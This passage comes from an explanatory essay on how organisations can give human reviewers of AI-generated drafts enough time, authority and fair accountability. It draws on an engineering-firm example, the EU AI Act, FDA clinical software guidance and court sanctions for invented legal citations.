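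The relief-valve firm could have its engineers write one report in ten unaided. Each of those reports would take 202 minutes longer, which adds about 20 minutes to the average report. They would also give the firm an up-to-date baseline for measuring time saved. Bara cites a similar recommendation of "manual days" for software teams, but nobody appears to have tested how much unaided work is enough.

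### Time to review

Skilled reviewers still need enough time. Naito expresses this as a condition that an organisation must meet for its reviews to have substance:

number of drafts × time needed per draft ≤ reviewing time available

Suppose the firm writes 200 reports a year and its engineers have 250 hours to check them, or 75 minutes each. Because drafts are so quick to produce, the firm takes on three times as many reports without hiring anyone. Each draft then gets a third of the time. The search formula from earlier predicts what happens to the errors:

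| | Now | Three times as many drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts per year | 200 | 600 |
| Hours for checking | 250 | 250 |
| Minutes per draft | 75 | 25 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 42% |
| Escaped errors per year | 8 | 70 |

The firm produces three times as many reports but misses almost nine times as many errors. If the engineers fully checked 200 drafts and released the other 400 unchecked, they would miss about 88 errors. Keeping the old detection rate would take 750 hours of checking, so the firm should make sure its engineers have that time before it accepts the extra work.

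Unlike a firm, which can refuse work, a patent office has to accept applications from anyone. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the reviewing load keeps growing, one round of hiring only delays the problem. At 30 percent growth a year, the load would double in about 2.6 years, so twice as many reviewers would keep up only until then.

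Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe similar pressure inside organisations, drawing on an industry panel and conversations with organisations rather than a systematic interview study. According to them, the person who drafted a document used to do about 80 percent of the work and the reviewer the other 20, and AI has reversed those shares. Someone who knows little about a subject can now generate a 50-page report within half an hour, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. Some reviewers cope by letting things through. Others burn out and leave, and their junior replacements may trust generated text more readily.

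Spending most of their time on checking doesn't necessarily leave reviewers worse off. In the example, checking takes 75 of the 98 minutes, but the engineer still saves more than three hours per report. Reviewers can become worse off when managers use up the savings by asking for more reports or employing fewer people. A senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang that the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If the amount of work stayed the same, each remaining engineer would have four times as much to review.

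Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, argues that checking is quickest for whoever did the original work. At the newspaper Bergens Tidende, a model writes a short version of each finished article, and the reporter who wrote the article checks it. An editor there estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes. A second check by an editor adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes.

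Trattner contrasts this with a survey in which office workers said each piece of "workslop", AI-generated work that only looks finished, took them nearly two hours to deal with. The reporter already knows what the summary should contain, while the office worker may first have to find out what a correct answer looks like.

The figures are estimates by one editor at the newspaper, which helps fund Trattner's research centre. Summaries of a finished article are also short and may contain fewer errors before review. Still, the argument suggests that drafts of whole reports are difficult to review, because no person has done the work. The relief-valve firm can partly compensate by giving each draft to an engineer who already knows the vessel, although that engineer may trust a remembered flow rate over a new data sheet.

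### Freedom to reject a draft

An engineer who rejects a draft may have to write the report from scratch. That takes 300 minutes, on top of the 15 spent specifying and waiting for the draft and the 75 spent checking it, so the report takes 390 minutes instead of the expected 98. If the firm's schedule allows only for that average, a single rejection puts the engineer almost five hours behind. Engineers in that position will tend to patch up drafts they should have rejected, even if the firm has never told them to.

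The firm can fix this by planning for rejections. If one draft in 20 has to be redone from scratch, the firm needs to allow about 15 extra minutes per report, which still leaves a saving of roughly three hours. It also has to watch for less obvious penalties for rejecting a draft, such as asking engineers to justify rejections but not acceptances, or basing bonuses on the number of finished reports.

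Reviewers can also reject drafts that are good enough, as METR's software maintainers did when they rejected some human-written code that their own projects had already accepted. The firm could have a second engineer review a sample of both accepted and rejected drafts.

### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers several of the conditions above. Suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. The design must also help overseers stay aware that they may trust the output too readily, which the article calls automation bias.

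*Article 26*, as shown on a European Commission page that predates the latest amendments, requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't specifically mention time to review, though support could reasonably include it.

None of this applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Many drafting tools may never come under these rules. According to the regulation's preamble, AI meant only to assist users or make a service more efficient doesn't count as having a safety function, so the relief-valve firm's tool would probably fall outside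 them.

Neither article requires anyone to measure the quality of review. Organisations must monitor how the system operates and keep its logs for at least six months, but the logs needn't record what reviewers missed. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 normally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it doesn't set how many errors they should catch. Making people aware of automation bias may not help much, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse after seeing flawed suggestions.

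### Clinical software in the United States

In the US, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from 29 January, explains the four criteria that exempt software has to meet. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

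To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that the software identify the information it needs, explain in plain language how its developers built and tested it, and show when a patient's data are missing. The software should put the most relevant information first to avoid overwhelming the reader. Software for urgent decisions can't qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The FDA also says that automation bias gets worse when decisions are urgent.

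Under the same guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed summary with a diagnosis, if the software meets the other criteria and a professional is meant to revise and finalise the text. Software that also analyses the image to produce the findings remains a device.

Developers may need to run usability tests "in some cases" to find out whether their software meets the last criterion, but the guidance doesn't ask them to measure how many errors clinicians catch. Clinicians could have all the evidence and still not look at it, or look at it and accept a wrong answer, as many of the dermatologists did. The missing measurement is a serious gap because the clinician's review partly replaces the FDA's for exempt software.

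### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have to verify what they file, whoever or whatever wrote it. In a 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, the American Bar Association told lawyers never to submit a model's output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", as LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) reports. The Bar Examiner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* notes that the opinion sets no single standard for how much checking is enough. Using a tool to review documents, for example, calls for more checking than using it to generate ideas.

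The opinion also says that a lawyer may need to check less where past experience with a tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. An article in the National Law Review criticises Mississippi's bar for adopting the same wording. The criticism seems right, because a lawyer who has never found an error in a tool's output may have missed some. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent even in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Newer tools may do better. The library also describes a state court rule that is more specific than the ABA's. It requires verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and that the citations are accurate.

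Courts have punished many lawyers for failing to check language model output. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Charlotin, lists decisions in which a party relied on invented material. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early and widely cited entry, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the citations.

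The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, by the software company Vaquill AI, counts the US decisions in the database that involve a lawyer: 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (Loudon, 2026) describes a recent case in which a New York court imposed $10,500 in sanctions on a lawyer and his firm. The lawyer admitted that he had not verified the brief.

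These counts can't show how often lawyers miss errors, because nobody knows how many filings began as model drafts or how many invented citations went unnoticed. An invented case is also one of the easiest errors to catch, since anyone can look it up, while a real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to spot.

Some courts now expect opposing lawyers to check citations too. ABA Journal reports that a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up an opponent's citations, which turned out not to exist, and said that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". Opposing lawyers have a good reason to look for mistakes, but their own clients may have to pay for the time. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in a New York case, a judge made the lawyer who had filed false citations pay nearly $39,000 to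 the lawyers who uncovered them.

Neither the ABA's test nor the state court rule requires law firms to measure how well their reviews work. Sanctions give lawyers a strong reason to check, but they come only after a lawyer has missed an error and someone has noticed it.

### Who takes the blame

All these rules rely on a person who answers for the result, and that person may not have been able to prevent the failure. Naito cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is held responsible for an automated system without having meaningful control over it. An engineer who gets 25 minutes per draft is in this position, because the engineer's name is on the report but the firm decided how long the review would take.

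Even a careful engineer with the full 75 minutes misses an error in 4 percent of reports. An engineer who reviews 50 reports a year has only a 13 percent chance (0.96⁵⁰) of getting through the year without missing one. If the firm punished engineers for every missed error it learned of, it would mostly be punishing bad luck, and engineers would have less reason to report errors they discovered later.

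Reports should still name the reviewer, because clients need to know who will correct a faulty report and people tend to check less when others bear the consequences. The organisation should also be held responsible for the conditions it controls. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a similar proposal by Green, under which institutions would have to justify and evaluate their AI systems and submit them to democratic review, instead of relying on individual overseers.

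Courts already do some of this. An Illinois court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 over a brief that misrepresented the law 14 times, and the lawyer's firm to pay $49,500, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. In a Pennsylvania case involving at least eight invented citations, the judge ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 and another to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

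Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a local lawyer had little time to review a brief with invented authorities because it reached him at the last minute. He still took responsibility for the errors. The judge found that he and two colleagues had all broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed the $3,000 sanctions only on the other two.

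The relief-valve firm can make such judgements fairer by recording how long each reviewer had, who set the deadline and whether the reviewer asked for more time. It can also seed errors to learn what a careful engineer normally catches. An engineer who had 75 minutes and never opened the data sheet should be held responsible for a wrong flow rate. If managers had cut the time to 25 minutes, they should bear most of the responsibility for the harm. It is fair to blame the engineer for not refusing to sign only if the firm lets engineers refuse without penalty.
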